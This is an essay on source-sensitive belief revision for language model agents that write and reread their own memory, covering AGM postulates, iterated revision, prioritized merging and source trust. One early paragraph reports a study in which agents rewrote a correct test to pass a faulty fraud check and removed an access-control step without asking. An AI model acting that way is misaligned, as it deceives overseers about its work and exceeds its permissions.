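# Source-sensitive belief revision for agents that write and reread their own memory

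## Agents that keep notes, and the basic theory of belief change

Belief revision means changing a set of beliefs to take in new information while keeping the set consistent. Logicians and computer scientists have studied it as a distinct subject since the mid-1980s, mostly for an idealised agent that receives one sentence at a time and ignores who sent it. Source-sensitive belief revision takes the sender into account. For example, a report about a server from the colleague who runs it deserves more weight than an old forum post, and an agent that treats the two alike will end up with worse beliefs.

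The question now matters in practice for language model agents, programs in which a large language model reads inputs, chooses actions and calls software tools. Many of these agents now have a lasting memory, where they write notes about what they have heard and done. When an agent rereads some of these notes days or weeks later, it often has no other record of the original exchange, and its earlier self has become one of its sources.

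### The loop of writing and reading

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, puts the loop into two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. A reading procedure R picks notes from the memory M. The language model π then chooses an action a from the input, those notes and the current goals g. Afterwards a writing procedure U updates the memory, using the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r.

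The memory enters the first equation only through R(M, x), so at each step the model acts only on the notes that R returns. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) gives the example of a user who plans a Saturday hike and later cancels it. If the agent retrieves the plan but not the cancellation, it answers from a plan that no longer applies. One memory store in the study hides cancelled and outdated records from retrieval by default, and with that setting it passed only 5% of the questions about retracted plans.

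Information can also be lost when the agent writes to memory. In Du's account, a good U, besides appending, summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and condenses its history as it goes. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first round of summarising but be gone by the third. Du says this hypothetical example mirrors problems reported in deployed assistants.

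The notes that do get through can change behaviour a good deal. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compares agents on the same task with and without a note from an earlier, harmless interaction. In one task, the agent faced a faulty fraud check and a correct test that exposed the fault. Without memory, it left the test's expected values alone in all 12 sessions, but it rewrote the test with each of the six notes that the model Sonnet 5 had written. In another task, a note left over from deleting a scratch file led an agent to remove an access-control step without asking, and it acted unsafely in all 10 runs.

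Foster (2026) concludes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent acting on a memory has to weigh its provenance, the recorded origin of the note. The agent should treat something it observed first-hand differently from a claim by an untrusted agent. How to weigh provenance is a question for the theory of belief change, which is easiest to follow through a small example.

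### Two questions, four situations

An agent working on a software project tracks two yes-or-no questions: whether the project uses the Postgres database (p) and whether the staging server, where the team tests changes before release, is up (s). It gets information from four sources: the user, a monitoring tool that checks the server, a web page (say, an old project wiki) and its own notes. The tool is reliable about s but provides no information about p.

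There are four possible situations, which logicians call possible worlds: p and s are both true, only p is true, only s is true, or neither is true. An agent that believes p and has no view on s has narrowed these to the two where p is true.

There are two ways to represent an agent's beliefs. A belief set K contains everything that follows from the agent's beliefs, so K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of a set of statements A. A belief set is infinite, because an agent that believes p is also committed to "p or q" for every statement q. A belief base is the finite list of statements the agent has actually stored, such as a file of notes.

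The difference matters as soon as something changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* shows this with an example about two people, Abe and Bob, which can be adapted to the project. Suppose one agent has stored p and s. A second has stored p and the rule "s if and only if p", because the deployment script starts the staging server exactly when the project is set up for Postgres. Both have the same belief set. If both then learn that p is false, the first agent still believes that the server is up, while the second concludes that it is down.

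If the second agent had written its conclusion, s, into its notes and lost the rule, it would have become the first agent. Belief sets cannot represent this. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, that the classical theory has no internal way to mark where a belief came from, or even whether the agent derived it.

To revise, the agent needs one more thing: a plausibility ranking. This orders the situations from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. The agent believes whatever holds in all the situations at rank 0. Suppose that the user has said p, the monitoring tool has reported s, and the agent knows that servers go down more often than projects change databases. A sensible ranking is then:

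| Rank | Situation | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | p, s | Postgres, server up |
| 1 | p, ¬s | Postgres, server down |
| 2 | ¬p, s | another database, server up |
| 3 | ¬p, ¬s | another database, server down |

### The AGM postulates

The classical theory, AGM, is named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) brought the two lines of work together. The model has three operations on a belief set K. Expansion, K + φ, adds a sentence φ and everything that follows from K and φ together, and removes nothing: K + φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}). Contraction, K ÷ φ, gives up φ. Revision, K ∗ φ, adds φ and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. The standard construction of revision first gives up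 ¬φ and then adds φ: K ∗ φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ.

The postulates are conditions that any rational revision should meet. The last two carry the label "supplementary".

| Name | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | The result is again a belief set. | K ∗ φ = Cn(K ∗ φ) |
| Success | The agent believes the new sentence. | φ ∈ K ∗ φ |
| Inclusion | The agent believes nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new sentence jointly imply. | K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ |
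| Vacuity | If the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent adds it and loses nothing. | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K ∗ φ = K + φ |
| Consistency | The result is consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself. | If φ is consistent, so is K ∗ φ |
| Extensionality | Wording makes no difference. | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ |
| Superexpansion | Revising by "φ and ψ" gives nothing beyond revising by φ and then adding ψ. | K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ∗ φ) + ψ |
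| Subexpansion | It also gives nothing less, provided ψ is compatible with the result of revising by φ. | If ¬ψ ∉ K ∗ φ, then (K ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) |

The two supplementary postulates express a familiar idea about choosing. If the fastest runner in the country lives in Lyon, she is also the fastest runner in Lyon. In the same way, if the most plausible situations where φ holds include some where ψ also holds, those are the most plausible situations where both hold. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) notes that the pair generalises inclusion and vacuity, since replacing φ with a trivially true sentence gives back those two earlier postulates.

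*Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting* (Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that Katsuno and Mendelzon proved in 1991. A revision operation satisfies the postulates if and only if it works as follows. Each belief set K has a ranking of situations, and the situations at the bottom are exactly those where everything in K is true. After revision by φ, the agent believes whatever holds in all the lowest-ranked situations where φ is true. An agent that meets the postulates therefore behaves as if it had such a ranking, whether or not anyone wrote one down. Writing one down for thirty yes-or-no questions would mean ordering more than a billion situations.

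### One revision, worked through

Under the ranking above, the agent believes p and s. It then reads on the wiki page that the project has moved off Postgres (¬p). Two situations fit this report, at ranks 2 and 3. The agent revises to the one with the lower rank, "¬p, s", so it now believes that the project uses another database and that the server is up.

Success holds, since the agent believes ¬p, and consistency holds too. Vacuity does not apply, because ¬p contradicted the old beliefs. The belief in s survived because, in this ranking, the server is running in the best situation without Postgres.

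If the user says only that the agent is wrong about at least one of the two things, ¬p ∨ ¬s, the ranking determines which belief the agent gives up. Three situations fit the report, and the lowest is at rank 1, so the agent keeps p and gives up s. An agent with the same belief set but with ranks 1 and 2 swapped would keep s and give up p. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, a critique of the AGM approach, use a case of this form to argue that a belief set alone cannot determine what a revision should yield.

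### Any report succeeds, whoever sent it

The worked revision did not depend on the report coming from a wiki. The inputs to K ∗ φ are the old beliefs and a new sentence, with no record of where the sentence came from. If the user now repeats that the project does use Postgres, the agent switches back. If it then rereads the wiki, it switches again. Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* states explicitly that the new sentence gets priority because the theory assumes it is more reliable than what the agent already believes. That assumption is often false for a stream of reports from users, tools and web pages.

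The usual defence of the success postulate is that φ stands for something the agent has already accepted, not just something it has heard. Friedman and Halpern grant that this makes sense of the postulate, but they object that it is hard to settle when an agent has accepted something. For example, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster, and who sees a textbook and a much lighter novel land together, will probably not drop the belief after one trial. The defence therefore assumes that the agent decides what to trust before the theory applies, and when its sources are unequal, that decision is most of the problem.

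Friedman and Halpern also mention a better repair for unreliable sensors, which is to separate the reading from the state of the world and revise by the reading. The agent then takes in "the wiki states ¬p", which is true, so the success postulate does no harm. But this adds a third yes-or-no question, which makes eight situations, and the ranking has to place those where the wiki is wrong against those where it is right. The ranking now includes the agent's opinion of the wiki, and the postulates don't specify what that opinion should be.

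Other logicians weaken the success postulate. In credibility-limited revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the agent has a set of credible sentences. It revises by a sentence in the set and ignores any other. Whether a sentence is in the set doesn't depend on who sent it, so the agent treats ¬p the same way whether it comes from the user or the wiki.

### No account of the next ranking

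The second gap appears when another report arrives. Revision by ¬p produced a belief set, but the next revision requires a ranking, and as Delgrande and colleagues observe, AGM does not specify how the ranking changes. The new ranking could be order A, which moves only the best ¬p-situation to the bottom, or order B, which moves both ¬p-situations below the others.

| Rank | Before | After ¬p, order A | After ¬p, order B |
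| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | p, s | ¬p, s | ¬p, s |
| 1 | p, ¬s | p, s | ¬p, ¬s |
| 2 | ¬p, s | p, ¬s | p, s |
| 3 | ¬p, ¬s | ¬p, ¬s | p, ¬s |

Both orders give the same beliefs, and both satisfy the postulates. The monitoring tool then reports that the server is down. Under order B the agent believes ¬p and ¬s, as expected. Under order A the lowest situation without a running server is "p, ¬s", so the outage report makes the agent go back to believing that the project uses Postgres.

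The postulates do constrain some sequences. When the second report is compatible with the beliefs left by the first, revising twice gives the same result as revising once by both together. The postulates don't guarantee this when the second report contradicts those beliefs, as it did here. In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) concluded that the AGM postulates are too weak to rule out improper responses to sequences of observations, and proposed four more. Researchers still disagree about which rule for repeated revision to adopt.

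A memory made of plain sentences has this gap. After reading the wiki, an agent with order A and an agent with order B would write the same note: "Not Postgres. Server up." Anyone who reads it later, including the agent itself, cannot recover which situation came second in the writer's order. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a similar loss. An agent sees several timeouts from a programming interface and stores "API X failed", which leaves out the possibility of a passing fault, such as a temporary limit on requests.

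### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory fills both gaps but requires numerical probabilities. Dividing the definition of conditional probability for p by the one for ¬p gives Bayes' rule in odds form, in which the odds of p after a report e equal the odds before it multiplied by P(e given p) / P(e given ¬p). For example, suppose the agent puts the odds of Postgres at 9 to 1. The wiki would state "not Postgres" with probability 0.6 if the true answer were not Postgres, and with probability 0.2 if it were. The multiplier is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so the odds fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The multiplier accounts for the source's reliability, and the new odds become the starting odds for the next report. Multiplying again for a second web page is correct only if the two pages err independently given the true answer, which they do not if one copied the other.

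## Should a newer report beat a more reliable one?

Bayes' rule gives the same odds whichever of two independent reports comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. In AGM revision, the latest report wins, however unreliable its source. Most work on repeated revision kept this feature and addressed the narrower question of how the ranking should change after each report.

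### Four postulates for a second report

Darwiche and Pearl replaced belief sets with belief states, which include everything the agent needs to revise again. Here, a belief state is a ranking. E denotes a belief state, and B(E) denotes the beliefs it yields. Each of the four postulates compares an agent that hears φ and then ψ with one that starts in the same belief state but hears only ψ.

| Name | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the ranking after φ |
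| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | If ψ implies φ, then B(E ∗ φ ∗ ψ) = B(E ∗ ψ) | Situations where φ holds keep their order among themselves |
| C2 | If ψ implies ¬φ, then B(E ∗ φ ∗ ψ) = B(E ∗ ψ) | Situations where φ fails keep their order among themselves |
| C3 | If φ ∈ B(E ∗ ψ), then φ ∈ B(E ∗ φ ∗ ψ) | A φ-situation that was below a ¬φ-situation stays below it |
| C4 | If ¬φ ∉ B(E ∗ ψ), then ¬φ ∉ B(E ∗ φ ∗ ψ) | A φ-situation that was below or level with a ¬φ-situation does not end up above it |

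C1 makes a vague report redundant once a more specific one arrives. Suppose the user first tells the agent that at least one of its beliefs p and s is wrong, and then that the server is down. The agent should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only that the server is down.

C2 applies when the second report contradicts the first. If the agent reads "not Postgres" on the wiki and the user then says "Postgres", its beliefs should be the same as if it had never opened the wiki.

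C3 protects confirmed beliefs. Under the ranking in the previous section, an agent that learns only "not Postgres" still believes that the server is up. If the monitoring tool had first confirmed that the server is up, it would be strange for that confirmation to make the agent drop the belief after learning "not Postgres".

If an agent would have no view on whether the server is up after hearing only "not Postgres", then under C4 it cannot conclude that the server is down when it has also heard an earlier report that the server is up. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, put this as the rule that no report can act as its own defeater.

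These postulates forbid some changes. After the wiki's "not Postgres", for example, the agent can't swap the two Postgres situations, since the report gave no reason to prefer either. But order A and order B from the previous section both satisfy all four postulates, so the postulates don't settle whether news of an outage should make the agent believe in Postgres again.

### Three rules on one sequence

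Three rules for reordering the situations dominate the literature, and *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Booth and Chandler, 2018) defines them side by side. Under all three, the agent moves the most plausible φ-situations to the bottom of the ranking. The rules differ in how the agent ranks the remaining situations.

In natural revision, the agent leaves everything else as it was, which produced order A. In lexicographic revision, it puts every φ-situation below every ¬φ-situation and keeps the old order within each group, which produced order B. In restrained revision, it changes the rest only where a φ-situation and a ¬φ-situation are tied, by putting the φ-situation lower.

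Natural and restrained revision can only give different results when the ranking has ties, so the example uses an agent that believes the project used Postgres (p) and has no view on whether the server was up (s). Both questions are about noon last Monday, so the facts cannot change while the reports come in. The agent reads in a log file that the server was up (s), then reads in the wiki that the project did not use Postgres (¬p), and finally hears from the user that the server was down (¬s). In the table, "<" means "more plausible than", and braces mark ties. All three columns start from {ps, p¬s} < {¬ps, ¬p¬s}.

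| Report | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | ps < p¬s < {¬ps, ¬p¬s} | ps < ¬ps < p¬s < ¬p¬s | ps < p¬s < ¬ps < ¬p¬s |
| ¬p | {¬ps, ¬p¬s} < ps < p¬s | ¬ps < ¬p¬s < ps < p¬s | ¬ps < ps < p¬s < ¬p¬s |
| ¬s | ¬p¬s < ¬ps < ps < p¬s | ¬p¬s < p¬s < ¬ps < ps | p¬s < ¬ps < ps < ¬p¬s |

After the wiki's report, the agent that uses natural revision drops the log file's report and no longer has a view on the server, although nothing it read contradicted the log file. Darwiche and Pearl made the same objection with the example of an animal that looks like a bird. As it comes closer, the observer sees that it is red. An expert then establishes that it is not a bird, and natural revision makes the observer give up the belief that the animal is red.

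Natural revision still satisfies C1 to C4. The fix is a fifth postulate, independence, which Booth and Meyer proposed at about the same time as Jin and Thielscher. If ¬φ ∉ B(E ∗ ψ), then φ ∈ B(E ∗ φ ∗ ψ). In words, if the agent would not reject φ after learning ψ alone, it should still believe φ after learning φ and then ψ. In the ranking, a φ-situation that was level with a ¬φ-situation must end up strictly below it. Independence is stronger than C3 and C4 combined. Lexicographic and restrained revision satisfy it, but natural revision does not.

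I would not call natural revision refuted, though, because it gives the right answer in another story with the same three reports in the same order. In Liberatore (2021), *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, a peasant tells a hunter about a strange bird in a thicket, and the village postman adds that he saw something red there. The hunter throws stones into the thicket and finds that there is no bird. The two men were joking, so he has no reason left to believe that anything red was there, and natural revision correctly drops that belief. The two cases differ only in where the reports came from. The observer saw the red animal himself, while the hunter heard about the colour from a man who was in on the joke.

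Lexicographic and restrained revision give different results in the last row of the table. When the agent hears that the server was down, it keeps believing "not Postgres" under lexicographic revision but returns to Postgres under restrained revision. Before the wiki's report arrived, accepting either "not Postgres" or "server down" would have meant rejecting the other, because the most plausible situation without Postgres had the server up and the most plausible one with the server down had Postgres. In such a case, restrained revision leaves the agent with the beliefs it would have had if it had heard only the later report.

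There are examples on both sides here too, and Booth and Meyer give one against lexicographic revision. Visitors to a wildlife park see a red creature in the distance. A local person remarks that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer and is clearly not a bird. Lexicographic revision gives the local's remark priority because it is newer than the sighting, so the visitors must conclude that the creature isn't red. Restrained revision keeps the sighting and drops the remark.

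A murder case from Darwiche and Pearl supports the other side. The police believe that exactly one of John and Mary is the killer. They get persuasive evidence against John, then against Mary. With restrained revision they conclude that John is innocent, while with lexicographic revision they conclude that both are guilty, which Darwiche and Pearl considered sensible. Booth and Meyer reply that this verdict assumes newer information should take precedence, and the wildlife park example shows that it sometimes shouldn't.

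I read both stories as being about the reliability of sources rather than recency. What the visitors see for themselves is more reliable than a stranger's generalisation, and persuasive evidence is more reliable than an opening assumption about the number of killers. Each rule gets the right answer when its treatment of old and new information happens to match the reliability of the sources. Liberatore reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, finding that no rule is best everywhere and that the choice depends on how the agent obtained the information. He sets aside the problem of how to choose.

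### If the world holds still, order carries no information

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue against the premise that all three rules share. In their example, someone comes home to three answering machine messages from friends, each giving an independent account of a party he missed. The order of the messages has no bearing on which friend is right, and they could just as well have arrived in another order. Historians may even give more weight to an older account of an ancient event because its writer lived closer in time to it.

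The preference for newer reports follows from two assumptions that each look harmless alone. The agent revises its beliefs whenever a report arrives, and every revision succeeds, meaning that the agent ends up believing the report. Under both assumptions, the agent ranks each report above all earlier ones.

Weakening success is not enough to remove the effect. Schwind and Konieczny's *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision* examines rules under which each report makes a statement only somewhat more plausible, so the agent may need to hear it several times before believing it. In one example, Yuko asks her friends about two products. Agathe recommends one, Betty recommends the other, and then three friends advise against both. Under one of these rules, Yuko concludes that both products are bad, but she would have concluded that both are good if the three critics had answered first.

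A plain ranking is too coarse to treat the friends equally. An agent that has heard p once and an agent that has heard it five times have the same ranking, with p below ¬p. One contrary report from an equally good source should leave the first agent undecided and the second still believing p. Schwind and Konieczny prove that no order-independent rule in the family they study can work from a ranking alone. The agent has to keep the reports themselves, or at least some kind of tally, and a tally is only as good as the agent's grounds for thinking that the five reports were independent.

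Delgrande and colleagues propose keeping the reports and sorting them by reliability. Their prioritized observation base is a list

σ = ⟨σ(1), σ(2), …, σ(n)⟩

in which σ(i) is the collection of reports at reliability level i, and a higher number means a more reliable source. Each report must be consistent in itself, but the reports may contradict one another. The same report can appear twice at one level, in case the agent wants to count. Prior beliefs get no special place and go in at some level like everything else.

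Reliability here describes a report's source, not how likely its content is. "The database is Postgres and the server is up" can never be more likely than "the server is up", but it is more reliable if it comes from the user and the shorter report comes from a stranger.

Prioritized merging turns such a list into a single body of beliefs, in such a way that higher levels always take precedence. The central postulate, prioritized monotonicity, is that reports at a lower level never make the agent give up anything it accepted on the strength of the higher levels. The other basic conditions are mild:

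- The result is consistent.
- If all the reports are compatible, the agent accepts all of them.
- Wording makes no difference, and neither do trivially true reports.

A further condition, right associativity, lets the agent merge the higher levels first and then bring in the next level down.

For example, suppose the wiki's ¬p is at level 1, the user's p is at level 2 and the monitoring tool's s is at level 3. The agent accepts s, then accepts p, and then rejects ¬p, whether it read the wiki first or last.

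Repeated revision is the special case in which each level holds exactly one report and a report's level is its place in the sequence, so that reliability equals recency. Delgrande and colleagues show that prioritized monotonicity, consistency and the acceptance of compatible reports together imply independence, and with it C3 and C4. Adding right associativity gives C1. Of the postulates for repeated revision that they examine, only C2 does not follow.

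The same conditions also imply a stronger one called recalcitrance, under which the agent keeps an earlier report whenever it is logically compatible with the latest one. Restrained revision fails this in the last row of the table, where the agent drops "not Postgres" even though it is compatible with "server down". So restrained revision isn't prioritized merging with recency as the priority. Merging can reach restrained revision's good verdict in the wildlife park more directly, by ranking the sighting of a red creature above the local's remark so that the sighting is kept. Similarly, if the evidence against John and against Mary ranks above the assumption of a single killer, merging gives the conclusion that both are guilty.

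The hunter's case is harder because a prioritized observation base takes reliability levels as given, whereas the silence in the thicket changed how reliable he thought his two informants were. An agent in his position would have to move the postman's report to a lower level afterwards, which it can do only if it recorded that the report came from the postman.

Delgrande and colleagues apply the argument only to rankings that sum up uncertain evidence about one particular situation. A ranking can also express general knowledge, such as that servers go down more often than projects change databases. The agent then treats incoming reports as certain facts about the case at hand. One outage is no reason to change the general knowledge, so instead of revising the ranking repeatedly, the agent collects its observations and looks up the most plausible situation that fits all of them.

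The other limit is that prioritized monotonicity is strict. A thousand independent web pages cannot outweigh one statement from the user if the user is ranked one level higher. Delgrande and colleagues mention a softer version, in which enough repetitions at one level overcome a contrary report at the next level up, and note that it is incompatible with their postulate. Numerical weights are the usual way to get the softer behaviour.

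### One statement or two

C2 bears directly on how an agent should write its notes. Suppose an agent starts with no views. The user says "the project uses Postgres and the server is up" (p ∧ s), and a better source then says "not Postgres" (¬p). Under lexicographic revision, the user's statement puts ps at the bottom and leaves the other three situations tied. Revising by ¬p then moves ¬ps and ¬p¬s to the bottom, still tied. The agent has therefore lost the user's report that the server is up, although the better source never mentioned the server.

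If the user instead says the same thing in two messages, first p and then s, the ranking after both is ps < ¬ps < p¬s < ¬p¬s. When ¬p arrives, the lowest situation that fits is ¬ps, so the agent still believes that the server is up. It would also believe this if the two messages had come in the opposite order.

When p and s arrive in one message, C2 requires the agent to lose its belief about the server. Since ¬p contradicts p ∧ s, the agent must believe what it would have believed if it had heard only ¬p, which includes nothing about the server. Schwind and Konieczny repeat an older, similar example in which someone learns that an electronic circuit's adder and multiplier both work, and then that the adder does not. Learning this gives them no reason to stop believing that the multiplier works.

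Delgrande and colleagues show that when there is one report at each reliability level, adding C2 to their other conditions leaves only one possible rule. The agent goes through the reports from most to least reliable, accepting each one whole if it is consistent with what it has already accepted and discarding it whole otherwise. If the agent started with no views and ranks its reports by recency, this rule yields the same beliefs as lexicographic revision.

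Discarding a whole report can be reasonable. In a passage quoted by Schwind and Konieczny, Lehmann imagines an agent that learns a long conjunction, a and b and so on through z, and later learns that the conjunction is false. If the agent learned this because the source proved unreliable, it has no reason to think the conjunction was even nearly right. But if a new fact contradicted the conjunction, probably only one or two of the parts are wrong, and the agent should keep believing most of them. C2 discards the whole conjunction in both cases, which is appropriate only when the source is discredited. The formalism can't represent the difference because its only input is the sentence.

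One alternative to C2 is to stay as close as possible to the rejected report. Among the situations that fit the better source, the agent picks those that differ from the report on the fewest yes-or-no questions. Given p ∧ s and then ¬p, it settles on ¬p ∧ s, keeping the report's claim about the server. The result now depends on which questions the agent treats as basic, but no longer on whether the user sent p and s in one message or two.

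The agent could also take in several statements in one step but keep them separate, so that if some later prove false, the others survive. Logicians call this parallel revision. Most work on it covers only a single step, but Chandler and Booth's *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* offers a method for extending the existing rules for repeated revision to the parallel case.

An agent with a memory divides information into separate statements when it writes its notes. "User: Postgres, staging server up" on one line is logically equivalent to the same content on two lines, but a program that accepts or rejects whole notes will treat them differently once a correction arrives. Merging notes to save space can therefore change later beliefs even when the summary is accurate. Splitting everything can also cause errors. If the user only thought the server was up because the deployment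 script starts it for Postgres projects, then an agent that gives up the Postgres claim should give up the server claim too. I think each note should hold one statement that could be wrong on its own, and the agent needs to record which statements depend on which.

### When the world moves

One argument for favoring the newer report is that the world changes. If a monitoring tool reported "up" on Monday and "down" on Friday, the two reports probably don't contradict each other. Delgrande and colleagues accept that putting newer reports first is reasonable when events can change the facts between reports.

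Logicians distinguish revision, used when an agent learns more about a fixed world, from update, used when it learns that the world has changed. The same sentence can call for different conclusions under each. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two servers, the main one or the backup, is running. If it discovers that the main server is running, it should revise its beliefs and conclude that the backup is off. If instead a colleague switches the main server on, the agent should update its beliefs and conclude that the main server is running and that the backup may or may not be. In both cases the agent might write "main server running" in its notes.

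Hunter and Delgrande (2011), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, define update by an action A as follows. Let κ be the set of situations that the agent considers possible. Then

κ ⋄ A = {w′ : A leads from w to w′, for some w in κ}.

The agent replaces each possible situation with the one the action would produce. In the example, the case where only the main server was running stays the same, and the case where only the backup was running becomes one where both are running.

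An agent that updates after every action and revises after every observation can end up with an impossible belief, as Hunter and Delgrande show with a chemistry example. An agent believes that it is holding litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in a base. It doesn't know which of the two is in a beaker. It dips the paper in and sees that the paper is still white. Updating for the dip leaves two possibilities, red litmus paper and blue litmus paper. Revising these by "still white" can leave the agent believing that it holds white litmus paper, even though litmus paper would have changed color. The AGM postulates allow this because they contain no information about what dipping does.

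The sensible conclusion is that the paper was never litmus paper. To reach it, the agent has to revise its beliefs about the time before the dip and then work forward again:

κ₀ = κ ∗ α⁻¹(A)
κ₁ = κ₀ ⋄ A

Here α⁻¹(A) is the set of earlier situations from which the action A would lead to what the agent observed. At the end, the agent believes that it is holding ordinary paper but has no view on what is in the beaker.

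Hunter and Delgrande assume that the agent's record of its actions is correct and that actions never fail. A software agent can't rely on that. If it runs a restart command and the server stays down, it may have been wrong about the server beforehand, or the command may have silently failed. In either case it needs to know what it did and when, as well as the latest reading.

Much of this can be treated as revision again if every statement includes the time it is about. Delgrande and colleagues, following Friedman and Halpern, point out that the truth of the statements must stay fixed, but the world itself can change. "The server was up at noon on Monday" keeps its truth value, even though that of "the server is up" changes from day to day. Once the times are included, Monday's "up" and Friday's "down" are compatible, and the argument that order carries no information applies again.

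A note therefore needs two times, the time of the fact and the time of the report. Suppose that an agent has these notes on Thursday at ten o'clock:

| Source | Content | Time of the fact | Time of the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring tool | Server up | Wednesday, 10:00 | Wednesday, 10:00 |
| User | Server down | Tuesday, 15:00 | Thursday, 9:00 |
| User | Server up after all; misread the chart | Tuesday, 15:00 | Thursday, 9:30 |

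At 9:15, before the correction, someone asks whether the server is up. An agent that lets the last write win would answer "down", based on a remark about Tuesday. Recording the time of the fact prevents that mistake, but the agent also needs the time of the report to tell which of the user's two statements about Tuesday corrects the other. The newer statement should win here, even though the facts haven't changed, because the user is correcting their own earlier statement. The gap between the fact and the report also affects reliability, as it does for the historians, because someone who describes an outage two days later may misremember it.

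To judge whether the server is up now, the agent needs to know when each report was made and assume something about how long such facts last. A day-old reading is weak evidence about whether a staging server is up, but very good evidence about which database a project uses. So a fresh report from a mediocre source can rightly beat the monitoring tool's day-old reading about the server, but lose to the user's month-old statement about the database. Before deciding whether a wiki page edited this morning should win or lose, the agent must know what period the page describes, since the edit may have only corrected a spelling mistake in a paragraph about last year's setup.

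## Trusting a source on some questions and not others

Prioritized merging gives each report a single level of reliability, but a source may be reliable on one part of its report and not on another. If the monitoring tool, which has no access to the database, reported "not Postgres, and the server is up", the agent should believe that the server is up and ignore the claim about Postgres. To do this, the agent has to give up the success postulate.

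### Refusing a report, or accepting part of it

Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, define credibility-limited revision from an ordinary AGM revision ∗ and the agent's set C of credible sentences:

K ∘ φ = K ∗ φ if φ is in C, and K ∘ φ = K otherwise.

In selective revision, the agent can accept part of a report. Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*, use a function f that replaces the report with another sentence, usually one that the report implies. The agent then revises by the replacement:

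K ∘ φ = K ∗ f(φ).

The two operations keep most of the basic AGM postulates, some of them under conditions.

| Postulate | Credibility-limited revision | Selective revision, if φ implies f(φ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | Holds | Holds |
| Success | Weakened: the agent believes φ or changes nothing | Weakened: the agent believes f(φ) |
| Inclusion | Holds | Holds |
| Vacuity | Holds only if every sentence compatible with the old beliefs is credible | Holds if f leaves such sentences unchanged |
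| Consistency | Holds if the old beliefs were consistent | Holds |
| Extensionality | Holds if C treats equivalent sentences alike | Holds if f does |

Fermé and Hansson keep vacuity by assuming that f never weakens a report that is compatible with the agent's beliefs. That is a poor assumption when sources differ, because an agent with no view on a question would have to believe the first stranger who answers it.

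Credibility-limited revision also conflicts with subexpansion, one of the two supplementary postulates. Hansson and colleagues imagine someone who won't believe that a dinosaur is alive in Australia and has no view on whether a tree species from the dinosaurs' time survives there. This person also won't believe a report that both are alive. Subexpansion would require them to believe in the tree after hearing that report, so Hansson and colleagues apply the postulate only when the agent accepts the first sentence, here the claim about the dinosaur. This removes the conflict, but the person still discards a plausible claim about a tree because it came with an implausible one about a dinosaur.

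*Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues, 2012) presents a later version, in which the agent ranks only the situations it finds credible and accepts a report if it is true in at least one of them. The agent might believe a friend who mentions having lunch with her father, but not one who mentions having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II. Booth and colleagues adapt the Darwiche–Pearl postulates to this setting and find that the set of credible situations can only grow, so an agent that follows the adapted postulates can become more open-minded but never more sceptical.

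### Grouping the situations a source can't tell apart

Neither definition mentions the source. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) proposes a form of selective revision in which the source determines what the agent keeps. In its example, a doctor tells a patient that he has a throat infection and that the jewel in his necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel.

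The agent assigns each source a partition, which divides the possible situations into groups so that every situation is in exactly one group. Two situations share a group if the agent doesn't trust the source to tell them apart. Let Π(w) be the group that contains situation w. When the source reports φ, the agent first widens the report to every group it touches:

Π[φ] = the union of the groups Π(w) for all situations w where φ is true.

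The agent then revises as usual and believes whatever holds in the lowest-ranked situations in Π[φ]. It uses Π[φ] because if a source can't tell w from v, any evidence the source provides for w is equally evidence for v.

Suppose a configuration scanner reads the project's settings files. The agent trusts it on whether the project uses Postgres (p), but not on whether the staging server is up (s). The groups are {ps, p¬s} and {¬ps, ¬p¬s}. The agent currently believes that the project doesn't use Postgres and the server is up, with the ranking ¬ps < ¬p¬s < ps < p¬s.

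| Scanner's report | Situations where it is true | After widening | What the agent then believes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | ps, p¬s | ps, p¬s | p and s |
| ¬s | p¬s, ¬p¬s | all four | ¬p and s, as before |
| p and ¬s | p¬s | ps, p¬s | p and s |
| p if and only if s | ps, ¬p¬s | all four | ¬p and s, as before |

The agent treats "p and not s" exactly like "p", so it changes its mind about the database and still believes that the server is up. It learns nothing from "p if and only if s", because the scanner could not establish this without information about the server.

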